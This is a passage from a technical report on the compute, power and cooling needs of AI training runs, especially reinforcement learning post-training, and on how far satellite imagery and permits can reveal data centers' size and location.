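and adjusted the weights in proportion. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, the comparison carries no information, so the software throws the group away and generates another.

The computing needed for scoring varies a great deal. Comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one takes almost none. A coding task needs a separate virtual machine for every rollout, because the model has to run programs and tests. Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, trained its coding model Composer 2 this way. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says each of the company's clusters for such environments can manage hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once. The virtual machines run on ordinary processors, so they add to a run's power use but not to its count of AI chips.

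Some of the footprint may also belong to other companies. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes an RL run on Qwen3.5-397B, an open model with 397 billion weights. Mercor, which sells training tasks written by experts, rented its simulated office environments from the cloud company Modal and sent finished work to an outside AI model for grading. An inspector who counted the chips in Mercor's cluster would have missed the hardware that ran the environments and the grader.

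### Rollouts are inference, and they keep many chips waiting

Generating a rollout uses only the forward pass, at about 2 FLOP per active weight per token. Training on it takes the usual 6. If the run trains on each rollout once and discards few, then

RL compute ≈ 8 × active weights × tokens

and rollouts account for only a quarter of the arithmetic. They nevertheless take up most of the chips. In Mercor's large run, 12 servers generated rollouts while 8 trained, and in a smaller run the split was 4 to 2. Mercor's rule was to give rollouts as few chips as possible without making the training chips wait.

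A model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch weights and stored context from memory while most of its arithmetic units sit idle. The split in Mercor's run gives an idea of how idle they are. If 60% of the chips do a quarter of the arithmetic, each runs at about two-ninths the rate of a training chip. If the training chips ran at 30% utilization, the inference chips would be at about 7% and the whole cluster at 16%.

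When estimating the cost of models, Epoch AI similarly assumes 15% to 35% utilization for pretraining and fine-tuning, and 5% to 20% for RL. At the midpoints of these ranges, a FLOP of RL takes twice the chip-time of a FLOP of pretraining, so an RL run with the same total FLOP needs twice the megawatts to finish in the same number of days. Total FLOP therefore understates the physical footprint of RL relative to pretraining.

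### Rollouts can run on another continent

During pretraining, the chips have to exchange results about once a second, which is difficult over long distances. The chips that generate rollouts for reinforcement learning need new weights only every few minutes, and they send back finished text. *RL at 1T Scale*, a technical account by Prime Intellect, a company that builds open-source training software, reports that a rollout on a long coding task can take hours. A delay of a fraction of a second between continents is negligible by comparison.

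Developers therefore let the inference and training chips run independently. The inference chips load new weights whenever they are ready, and the training chips accept rollouts from slightly outdated versions of the model. Mercor's software tolerated a lag of three updates.

Cursor's Composer 2 training job used AI chips in three regions and ordinary processors in four, and a partner company, Fireworks AI, generated rollouts in the United States and Europe. After each training step, the training cluster uploaded the new weights to commercial cloud storage and each inference cluster downloaded them, so the clusters didn't need a direct connection.

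This works partly because an RL step changes the weights very little. Composer 2 has just over a trillion weights, or about a terabyte at 8 bits each. Sending all of them every five minutes would take a connection of nearly 30 gigabits per second. Cursor sent only the differences, which compressed to a handful of gigabytes. Sending five gigabytes every five minutes takes a little over 0.1 gigabits per second, which a household fiber line can carry.

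Traffic in the other direction can be heavier. With a mixture-of-experts model, developers, including Cursor, often record which parts of the model handled each token so that the training chips can repeat those choices. Prime Intellect says that sending these records can take tens of gigabits per second in large deployments. That would strain a cheap long-distance link but is well within the capacity that large data centers buy.

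Thus, only a minority of the servers in an RL run may be updating the weights. In Mercor's case it was 8 of 20. A developer could put the other 12 anywhere with a decent connection. They would do the same kind of work as servers answering customers' questions, and their power draw would probably lack the regular rhythm of synchronized training.

### What published runs used

The table below covers the published runs with enough detail to convert into chips, megawatts and days. Besides Evon and Mercor's model, it includes the models with 4 and 9 billion weights that Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* to keep notes in files during long tasks. It also includes Prime Intellect's measurements of how fast its software could train GLM-5, an open model with about 800 billion weights, on software engineering tasks.

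| Run | Base model | Chips | Time | GPU-hours | FLOP | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMG-RL-9B, RL | Qwen3.5, 9 billion weights | 8 | 23 hours | 186 | 3 × 10^19 to 1.3 × 10^20 | 12 kW |
| Evon, RL | Nemotron 3 Nano, 32 billion | 256 H200 | 3 hours | 763 | 10^19 to 5 × 10^20 | 370 kW |
| Evon, fine-tuning | as above | 256 H200 | 2.8 days | 17,205 | 1.9 × 10^22 | 370 kW |
| Evon, continued pretraining | as above | 256 H200 | 5.7 days | 35,100 | 3.1 × 10^22 | 370 kW |
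| Mercor, RL | Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 160 | – | – | – | 230 kW |
| GLM-5 speed test, RL | GLM-5, about 800 billion | 224 H200 | under 5 minutes a step | up to 19 a step | up to 1.3 × 10^19 a step | 320 kW |

Mercor and Prime Intellect report servers rather than chips, so their chip counts in the table assume eight chips per server, the usual number. The entries for Mercor and for Luo and colleagues also assume that the chips are H100s. The FLOP figures for RL use Epoch AI's utilization range of 5% to 20%, except for the low end for Evon's RL run, which comes from counting tokens. Luo and colleagues report 120 to 140 GPU-hours per model, which covers only the six chips used for training. The table also includes the two chips that their settings list for generating rollouts.

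The number of chips for Evon's RL run is the least certain entry. The saved configuration lists 32 servers of eight chips, but it may not match the actual run, since a sister experiment used 16 servers when its configuration listed 30. With 128 chips (16 servers), Evon's run would have taken six hours at 185 kW.

Evon's RL run also shows how far off a FLOP estimate can be. Its 763 GPU-hours at 5% to 20% utilization would mean 1.4 to 5.4 × 10^20 FLOP. But the run had 40 steps of 2,048 rollouts, and the median rollout at the last step was about 2,500 tokens long. If the average was 4,000, the rule for RL gives about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, or 0.3% of the chips' peak. Including prompts and tool outputs would raise the FLOP count somewhat. The same chips generated rollouts and trained the model, so each job had to wait for the other, and a small model spread over 256 chips leaves much of each chip unused.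 For small RL runs, GPU-hours are a better guide than FLOP to the physical resources needed.

Prime Intellect's figure comes from a demonstration of unstated length, but it can be used to estimate the size of a longer run. At five minutes a step, 40 steps would take about 750 GPU-hours, and 1,000 steps would take about 19,000 GPU-hours over three and a half days. Regardless of the run's length, the cluster draws about a third of a megawatt while it trains one of the largest open models.

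Such small runs can still change a model a great deal. Luo and colleagues' one-day run raised the 9-billion-weight model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 14.8% to 27.6%. A 122-billion-weight model from the same family scored 22.0% without this training. Evon's RL stage raised its accuracy on 5,000 mathematics problems from 51.0% to 85.8%, although Raj and colleagues attribute 94% of that gain to the model learning to present its answers in the expected format. The run also unintentionally raised the share of questions the model answered in English on a reading test in Indian languages from 8.7% to 91.7%, because no reward depended on the language of the answer.

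### When reinforcement learning approaches the size of pretraining

None of the runs in the table would be noticeable in a large company's electricity bill, but post-training at some companies has grown far larger.

Cursor is the clearest case, because it started from models that others had pretrained and then used more compute than they had. According to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, Cursor disclosed that RL for its earlier model Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining the base model. Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Lee Robinson of Cursor said in March 2026 that about a quarter of the compute in Composer 2 came from the base and three quarters from Cursor's own training, according to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The figure is fairly firm because it comes from a Cursor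 employee, but the three quarters includes continued pretraining as well as RL, and Cursor has not disclosed the split.

Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that 85% of the total compute for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, went to Cursor's own post-training. Digital Applied (2026) attributes this figure to an estimate by DataCamp, an online education company, and the text of Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* does not include it. The figure is at least plausible, because it implies only a modest increase for a release that Cursor credits partly to more training. Composer 2.5 and its predecessor use the same base model, so if the base's share of total compute fell from 25% to 15%, Cursor's own training grew from 3 times the base's compute to 5.7 times, a little less than double.

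Nobody has published the totals in FLOP, so these figures are rough estimates. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active weights. Assuming Moonshot pretrained it on 15 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Cursor's share, three quarters of the compute for Composer 2, would then be about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Over 90 days, this would take 2,300 to 9,300 Blackwell chips running at 5% to 20% of their 16-bit peak speed, and 5 to 19 MW of IT power. The estimate could be off by a factor of several in either direction. For instance, Cursor may have counted compute in chip-hours, which would make its share of the FLOP smaller. If the estimate is roughly right, this post-training run used about a thousand times the energy of Evon's fine-tuning and is at the bottom of the range where satellite searches can work.

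An observer watching Cursor would also never have seen the pretraining, because Moonshot had already done it on its own chips and published the weights. Cursor says it is training its next, much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute, and mentions the million H100e of Colossus 2.

The evidence about xAI is older and less direct. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used ten times as much compute on RL as it had for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Grok 3's RL compute is unknown, so this doesn't give RL's share of Grok 4's compute. A slide at the launch appeared to show as much RL as pretraining, though it was ambiguous. If the two were equal in chip-time but RL ran at half the utilization of pretraining, RL would account for a third of their combined FLOP.

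Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, scaling up from what is known about Grok 3 based on xAI's public statements, which it calls vague. If RL took half of that, or 123 million H100-hours, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 51 days for it and would draw 145 MW of IT power throughout. An RL run of this size has the footprint of a frontier pretraining run, and at least half the sites in Epoch AI's database could not supply that much power.

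More RL does not always make the final run bigger. GPT-5 relied heavily on RL, but Epoch AI estimates that its training took less compute than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably still took more compute in total once experiments are included, since OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Work on RL can increase a company's chip use without producing one large run to detect.

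### How much a model learns from each FLOP

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that RL is a very inefficient way to get information into a model. In pretraining, the model learns something from every token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16 bits of information, and a model that has already trained on a lot of text can predict most of that, which leaves roughly 3 bits to learn.

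In RL, the model may write thousands of tokens before it finds out whether it succeeded. Success or failure is at most one bit, and that only when the odds are even. For a task the model solves with probability p, the information is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.47 bits at p = 0.9. Reasoning models around the time of OpenAI's o1 wrote at least 10,000 tokens per attempt, so they received less than 0.0001 bits per token. Tasks that take a person an hour or two may need a million tokens. By this reckoning, RL supplies between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

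Ord cautions that these are upper limits, and that neither method necessarily gets near them. He notes that partial credit increases the information in a reward. He also notes that whether a task was solved may be far more valuable information than the exact wording of a stranger's comment on a website.

Evon's RL run supports this last point. Its roughly 82,000 rollouts, at one bit each, gave the model about ten kilobytes of feedback, less than the text of a short article. That was enough to change how it presented its answers and which language it wrote them in. A small run can evidently have large effects despite low information per FLOP, as long as the lesson is narrow and the model already has the underlying ability.

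Ord similarly explains RL's success by arguing that it teaches narrow skills deeply but does little for breadth. Earlier RL systems that mastered one video game often got worse at others. Newer evidence is mixed. Mercor found that training its models on consulting, banking and legal tasks also improved their scores on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, but did not measurably change their scores on two tests of academic knowledge and reasoning. If breadth has to come from training on many kinds of task, a developer who wants a broadly capable model needs far more RL than a developer who wants a specialized one.

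Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* concludes that further scaling of RL will soon be impractical and that most future gains will have to come from longer reasoning at the time of use. A gain that takes 100 times more inference per use typically takes 10,000 times more RL during training. Developers could make such increases at first because they started from almost no RL. When RL is 1% of pretraining compute, multiplying it by ten raises total training compute by 9%. When RL equals pretraining, the same step multiplies the total by 5.5.

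Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to this second argument but not to the information argument. It first objects that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year, so longer reasoning may not stay expensive. It also considers the data on RL scaling thin. The 10,000 figure comes chiefly from two charts of mathematics competition scores that OpenAI published with o1, after removing the numbers from the horizontal axes. Across a hundredfold increase in compute, inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, and RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. Read literally, those figures imply that RL would need about 4,000 times more compute to match the 60-point gain. Rounding the ratio of the slopes to one half gives 10,000. A small change in how one reads the charts changes the answer by more than a factor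 of two.

Epoch AI thinks it matters more that the slope depends on the method. In one comparison, a newer RL algorithm improved more than twice as fast with added compute as GRPO, though at much smaller scales than o1. OpenAI had little reason to economize on RL while RL was a small part of its spending, so its early results may be a poor guide to what is possible now. Epoch AI still agrees with Ord that, for tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking, adding inference is often cheaper.

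The information argument does not settle this dispute either. If RL needed a constant 10,000 times more compute than pretraining for the same gain, its curve would start later but rise just as steeply. The curve would be flatter only if returns fell faster than in pretraining as RL grows, and so far the public evidence for that is a few charts without units. Cursor's plans suggest that at least some developers expect larger runs to be worthwhile.

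### What decides the size of a run

Small and large RL runs differ mainly in their number of rollouts. For a model with 32 billion active weights, generating and learning from a rollout of 100,000 tokens takes about 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 400 million rollouts. Luo and colleagues used 12,800, and Evon about 82,000. A developer can teach one habit with tens of thousands of rollouts, but needs far more to cover many kinds of work, and more still if each task is long.

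The choice of tasks matters too, because some rollouts go to waste. With 16 attempts at a task that the model solves with probability p, the chance that all 16 get the same result is

p^16 + (1 − p)^16

This is negligible at p = 0.5 but 19% at p = 0.9. In one of Gnani.AI's unreleased experiments, the software discarded 35% to 49% of the groups of attempts at mathematics and multiple-choice tasks. Generating replacements made each step 2.27 times slower than in a similar run without those tasks. A poorly chosen set of problems can therefore double a run's chip-time without teaching the model anything more.

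The power draw then depends on the developer's deadline. Fine-tuning on the scale of Evon's can draw 370 kW for three days or 12 kW for three months. RL is even easier to spread over more time or more sites, because most of its chips don't need to be near one another. The smallest job, the LoRA run on a home computer, would take an H100 about 55 minutes. If RL took half of Grok 4's chip-time, it used about 130 million times as much chip-time as that LoRA run.

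## Cooling, power equipment and buildings at each scale

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses leaves it as heat. A chip moves electric charge through billions of tiny switches, and the resistance of the circuits turns the energy into heat. Only a few watts leave the building as signals on data lines, according to O'Reilly's *Cooling Your Data Center*. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gives the engineers' rule that one kilowatt of electricity for IT equipment produces about one kilowatt of heat.

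Cooling capacity therefore follows power, but it has to be somewhat larger than IT power because power converters and lighting also give off heat. A site that draws 100 MW needs equipment that can remove nearly 100 MW of heat, whatever its chips are computing.

### From the chip to the outside air

In a typical large data center, heat passes through three loops of air or liquid (Masanet, 2026, *Estimating data center water use*). The IT loop takes heat out of the racks, either with fans that blow air through the servers (air cooling) or with a coolant that flows through metal plates attached to the chips (liquid cooling). A heat exchanger then passes the heat to the building's water loop, which carries it to a chiller.

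The chiller is a large refrigerator. A fluid with a low boiling point absorbs heat from the water and evaporates. A compressor then squeezes the vapor until it is hotter than the surroundings. The vapor gives up its heat either directly to outdoor air or to the third loop, which carries the heat to a cooling tower.

The compressor uses a lot of electricity. Ontiveros and colleagues attribute 60% to 80% of a data center's non-IT electricity to cooling, and most of that to chillers. In a traditional air-cooled hall, the chiller cools water to 7°C so that air reaches the servers at 22°C. Liquid cooling can work with much warmer coolant. Masanet calculates that if the coolant can enter the racks at 45°C, outdoor air as warm as 40°C can cool it without a chiller.

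"Liquid-cooled" describes only how heat leaves the servers. *Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid* (Alston, Love and Haider, 2026) points out that the same servers can sit in a building with or without cooling towers.

### Chillers, cooling towers and dry coolers

An air-cooled chiller sits on the roof or beside the building and combines a refrigerator with fans that blow its heat into the air. The largest have long cooled about 2 MW each, and Trane Technologies' *Decoding Data Center Energy Consumption* announces one of 3 MW. Air-cooled chillers use no water, but Ontiveros and colleagues cite a 2 MW model that needs 500 kW of electricity when the outside air is at 35°C, which alone would add 25% to the site's IT power.

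An evaporative cooling tower sprays warm water through a stream of air, and some of the water evaporates and cools the rest. A large tower can remove 7 to 8 MW of heat, about as much as three or four air-cooled chillers of the usual size. Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about 0.67 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of heat, so removing one kWh by evaporation alone takes about 1.5 liters. Operators also have to drain some water regularly, because minerals build up in what remains. If they let the minerals reach three times their original concentration, the tower takes in 1.5 times as much water as it evaporates. The Federal Energy Management Program's *Cooling Water Efficiency Opportunities for Federal Data Centers* says that raising the concentration from three times to six cuts the intake by a fifth.

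At 1.5 liters per kWh, a site with 100 MW of IT power would evaporate about 3.6 million liters a day, or just under a million US gallons. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) similarly finds that large evaporative sites often need more than a million gallons on a peak summer day. Some planned sites may need eight million.

A dry cooler works like a car radiator. Fans blow outside air over pipes of warm liquid, without evaporating water or using a compressor. The largest dry coolers remove about 2 MW of heat and have more than 20 fans. A dry cooler can't cool the liquid below the outside air temperature, so sites that need colder liquid also need a chiller for hot days.

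This dependence on temperature explains why published figures for dry cooling disagree. A table in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives dry-cooled sites a PUE 1.25 to 1.40 times that of sites with evaporative towers. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, simulated liquid-cooled data centers in 57 cities, with coolant entering the racks at 20°C to 50°C, and found nearly the same median PUE for dry cooling (1.075) and evaporative cooling (1.083). Dry cooling did better in about three quarters of the combinations of climate and coolant temperature. Much of this is because a fan that turns 10% slower uses 27% less energy, so dry coolers with slow fans can use less electricity than towers whose spray pumps run constantly.

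The simulations assume very efficient power equipment, and warmer coolant also makes the chips draw more power. In San Francisco, with evaporative cooling, total energy use was lowest with coolant at only 21°C. Uptime Institute's *Dry cooling energy performance can rival evaporative cooling* (2026) nevertheless reached the same general conclusion as the simulations from a sample of operating data centers.

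| Outdoor equipment | Heat removed per large unit | Water use per kWh of IT energy | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller | 2 to 3 MW | None after filling | Above 1.25 on a hot day |
| Evaporative cooling tower | 7 to 8 MW | 0.4 to 2.6 liters, more in some older designs | 1.07 to 1.18 with liquid-cooled servers |
| Dry cooler | Up to 2 MW | None after filling | 1.07 to 1.19 with liquid-cooled servers |

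Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loop of a 100 MW site takes 0.5 to 1.5 million liters of water, no more than eight American homes use indoors in a year.

Existing data centers vary as widely as the simulated ones. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025) puts the national averages for 2023 at a PUE of 1.4 and 0.36 liters of water per kWh. Google, which relies on cooling towers, has a very low PUE but uses more than a liter per kWh, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. Microsoft averages 0.3 liters per kWh but uses more than 2 at its sites in Phoenix, where the air is hot and dry.

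An operator could therefore avoid a conspicuous water bill, but would need three or four times as many large outdoor units.

### Substations, generators and turbines

A large site takes its electricity from high-voltage transmission lines. Transformers at a substation on or near the site lower the voltage, and other equipment distributes the power to the halls. Substations in the United States usually stand outdoors on a gray slab, while those in China are often inside a building with only the cables visible, according to Epoch AI.

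The size of the grid connection only roughly indicates how much power the site uses. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) defines interconnection capacity as the most power a data center asks its utility for, which covers the whole facility plus a safety margin.

Batteries keep the servers running for the first moments of a power cut, until backup generators take over. Most generators burn diesel and stand in rows along the building. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) lists units of 125 to 2,000 kW. Backing up one building at OpenAI's Abilene site, which Epoch AI estimates at 147 MW of facility power, would take about 74 of the 2,000 kW units. Backup equipment accounts for about 45% of what data centers spend on power equipment, according to McKinsey's *Beyond compute* (2025). Epoch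 AI finds that backup capacity used to be a good indicator of a site's peak power, but that the largest AI sites increasingly install much less than they would need to run at full load.

Some sites also generate their main power supply with gas turbines, often so they can open before the grid connection is ready. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* covers single turbines of about 17 to 287 MW, so four of the largest could power a 1 GW site. Noise measured 300 to 380 meters from one to three turbines ranges from 68 to 82 decibels, compared with 40 to 59 decibels reported in neighborhoods near data centers.

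### From a gigawatt down to a shipping container

The table shows what a site needs at five sizes, each a tenth of the one above. Power is facility power, assuming a PUE of 1.2. The chip counts assume Nvidia's Blackwell racks, with 2.09 kW of IT power and about 2.5 H100e per GPU. The cooling unit counts exclude spares.

| Facility power | Computing capacity | Blackwell GPUs | Floor area | Outdoor cooling | Power connection |
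|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 1,000,000 H100e | 400,000 in 5,500 racks | Many large buildings | 300 to 500 air-cooled chillers, or more than 100 towers | Transmission lines and large substations, often with gas turbines |
| 100 MW | 100,000 H100e | 40,000 in 550 racks | One large building | 30 to 50 chillers, or 10 to 14 towers | Transmission line and a dedicated substation |
| 10 MW | 10,000 H100e | 4,000 in 55 racks | About 2,000 square meters | 3 to 5 chillers, or one or two towers | Roughly all that one local distribution line can carry |
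| 1 MW | 1,000 H100e | 400 in 5 or 6 racks | About 200 square meters | One chiller | A transformer on a local line |
| 100 kW | 100 H100e | 40, about half a rack | About 30 square meters | Two to six ordinary air-conditioning units | Ordinary commercial supply |

**1 GW.** A site this size is a campus. Abilene has eight buildings that together draw about 1.2 GW, along with substations, gas turbines and rows of air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana covers 1,200 acres (nearly 5 square kilometers). Project Bolt, proposed for Pennsylvania, would have up to 18 buildings with a total of about 5 million square feet (460,000 square meters) of floor space.

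**100 MW** is about the power capacity of a single modern AI building. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) describes three, each with 79 MW of IT power, cooling towers and backup generators. Epoch AI estimates that the first holds about 40,000 H100e, the second 48,000 and the third 111,000, because Google filled each with newer chips than the last. Computing capacity at a given power can also be much lower than the table implies. The first building at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 42 MW of IT power and only 19,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). At that rate, a 100 MW site would hold fewer than 40,000 H100e.

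**10 MW.** In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect a site with 10,000 H100e to fit in about 2,000 square meters and to use cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. Such equipment would be unusual in a building that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

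The cooling towers are the weak part of this argument. Even a gigawatt site can operate without them, as Abilene does, and a 10 MW site could use three to five air-cooled chillers instead. That would still be a lot of cooling for a building of 2,000 square meters, but the equipment would look less out of place. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100e also fits Blackwell better than older chips, since 10,000 actual H100s would need about 14.5 MW of IT power.

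**1 MW.** Manufacturers' standard designs for this size use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices have the same equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten report that central chillers serve 3% of American commercial buildings but 19% of commercial floor space. Scaling down from the 10 MW site suggests a building of about 200 square meters, although an operator could put the servers in a larger one.

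A **100 kW** installation fits in a 12-meter shipping container, which manufacturers sell with the racks and cooling already installed. Two to six units cool it in the same way as ordinary air conditioners, each with a condenser outside. Packaged air conditioners of similar capacity serve 43% of American commercial buildings. At 480 volts, the container draws about 120 amperes, an ordinary load for a small business.

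### Where the runs fall on this scale

A 90-day pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP on 73,000 Blackwell GPUs needs 180 to 210 MW of facility power, about the load of one and a half buildings at Abilene. Backing up the full load would take about 100 large diesel generators.

A run of 10^25 FLOP on the same schedule needs about 2 MW. One of the largest air-cooled chillers could remove its heat, and one 2,000 kW generator could back it up. The run requires no more outdoor equipment than a mid-size hospital does.

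The reinforcement learning runs of 160 to 224 chips that Mercor and Prime Intellect describe are even smaller. Two hundred H100s in 25 servers draw 350 to 410 kW including cooling, about as much as four of the containers described above. An eight-chip fine-tuning run draws 14 to 16 kW, slightly more than a fast home charger for an electric car, and needs about as much air conditioning as one large American house.

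The largest post-training runs are much higher on the scale. By rough estimates, Cursor's training of Composer 2 needed close to 10 MW, and RL for Grok 4 may have needed nearly as much power as the 10^27 FLOP pretraining run.

These figures are for the equipment each run would need at its own site. At Abilene, a 10^25 FLOP run would use about 0.2% of the existing power.

### Buildings that show less than their power

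Some large buildings have no obvious cooling equipment. Epoch AI reports that standard Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers have no visible cooling fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Ontiveros and colleagues found the same at an AWS campus in Manassas, Virginia, where the largest building has 50 MW of IT power. They infer that the building draws in outside air through slatted openings in its walls, passes it through the servers and blows it out with roof fans, as some Microsoft and Meta buildings do. On hot days, such systems cool the incoming air by evaporating water into it.

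The inference fits AWS's water use. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a study that AWS paid for, found that AWS used the least water per kWh of any large operator that publishes a figure.

A building cooled this way still needs substations and generators, and it has to move a lot of air. By the rule of thumb of 165 to 170 cubic feet a minute per kilowatt, 50 MW of servers need about 4,000 cubic meters of air a second. The openings for that much air have to be large, but they can be in the walls, where a camera directly overhead can't see them.

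Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power. ASHRAE's *Energy and Thermal Efficiency*, guidance from the American association of heating and cooling engineers, recommends liquid cooling for AI racks because they routinely exceed 50 to 120 kW, which is too much for air cooling. Typical cloud racks use 15 to 20 kW.

Data centers can also send their heat somewhere other than the outside air. Google cools one in Finland with seawater, and Masanet lists rivers, the ground and nearby buildings that need heating as alternatives. Such sites can use fewer fans, or none, but they have to be near the water or the buildings they heat.

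Liquid cooling has the opposite effect from the AWS design. The heat still needs outdoor equipment, but the building can be much smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten's 2,000 square meters would allow about 4 square meters per rack for 15 to 20 kW racks, and 36 square meters per Blackwell rack. The 55 Blackwell racks of a 10 MW site would therefore fit easily in a hall of a few hundred square meters. Zhang and colleagues cite longer-term projections of 500 to 600 kW per rack. At 600 kW, the site would need about a dozen racks, and its chillers and generators could take up more ground than the hall.

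## What satellite images show, and where they stop working

Satellites can photograph the cooling units, generators and substations that stand outside most large AI data centers. Analysts use these images to estimate how much power a site could draw and, with more guesswork, how many chips it holds. Epoch AI's database uses the most detailed public method, which works well once somebody knows where a site is. Finding an unknown site from images alone is much harder, and there is little evidence on how small a site analysts can find that way.

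### Most searches begin with documents

Researchers at Epoch AI usually learn about a data center from a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or someone else's database. They learned about new Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*, then read that some were in Madison County. They searched satellite images of the county, which covers about 1,900 square kilometers, and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana.

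Sometimes one search turns up another site. While looking for part of Prometheus, Meta's data center in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers noticed Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park. When images don't settle the location, the researchers use AI tools to search for documents that give an address. Construction permits are especially useful. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data center normally needs an air quality permit. The application gives the number and size of the generators and sometimes includes blueprints.

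Documents are harder to get in China. According to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), its biggest data center tenant files no annual report with American regulators, several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and most primary sources are in Chinese. Published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15.

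A government could try to photograph everything instead of relying on documents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists prices for commercial images from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, photographing China's 9.6 million square kilometers once would cost about $144 million. A large government could afford that, but its analysts would then have to search an area about 5,000 times the size of Madison County.

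The Federation of American Scientists doubts that searching satellite images would find even the largest sites, because their buildings can look too generic to pick out unless the analyst already knows where they are. A long flat roof could belong to a warehouse, although trucks and loading bays along the walls would identify it as one. Substations near a large building may supply other customers. Clouds can also hide a rainy region for long periods.

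### Dating construction and measuring the cooling equipment

Once the researchers have a location, they use images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites to work out when each building went up. The images are free and frequent but coarse. Each pixel covers 10 meters on a side, which is enough to show when crews cleared the land and when the roofs went on.

Estimating power takes much finer images, because the fans on the cooling equipment are small. The table gives the size in pixels of a 5.5-meter fan on a large cooling tower and a roughly one-meter fan on an air-cooled chiller.

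| Pixel size | Cooling tower fan | Chiller fan | What analysts can do with the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m (Sentinel-2) | Half a pixel | A tenth of a pixel | Date land clearing and roofs |
| 3.5 m (newest commercial thermal images) | 1.6 pixels | 0.3 pixels | See which large units are warm |
| 50 cm | 11 pixels | 2 pixels | Identify substations, generators and cooling towers |
| 30 cm | 18 pixels | 3 pixels | Count and measure fans |

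At 30 cm resolution, an analyst can identify the type of cooling unit, count the units, and count and measure the fans on each one. Chiller fans are barely visible, though, and the Federation of American Scientists recommends finer images for them. Such images usually come from companies such as Airbus and Vantor, which will also point a satellite at a chosen place for a fee. A recent high-resolution image can cost several thousand dollars, so researchers buy few. For Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI has seven such images from about three years of construction.

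### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI built its cooling model from the published specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The researchers looked for the relationship between a unit's cooling capacity and features that are visible from above: the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. They then calculate

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

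The cooling overhead allows for the heat from power converters and lighting, and is somewhere between 1 and the peak PUE.

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these details, the model estimates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. An ordinary large tower removes 7 to 8 MW, about a quarter as much, so an analyst who counted towers without measuring the fans would have greatly underestimated the building's capacity.

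A permit for the building provides a check, because it lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons a minute counts as one "ton" of cooling tower capacity, and one ton removes 4,396 watts of heat:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The estimate from the image is within 1% of the permit's figure. But the permit confirms only how much heat the towers could remove, and observers usually want to know how much power the servers use. If Google's peak PUE is 1.2, the cooling overhead is at most 1.2, so 210.5 MW of cooling could support 175 to 210 MW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates 237 MW of IT power for the whole Omaha site, which has three buildings of 79 MW each. If the building in the image is one of those three, its towers have more than twice the capacity its servers need. Spare towers may be part of the reason. Epoch AI also used regulatory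 filings for its estimate, and someone with only the image would have greatly overestimated the building's IT power.

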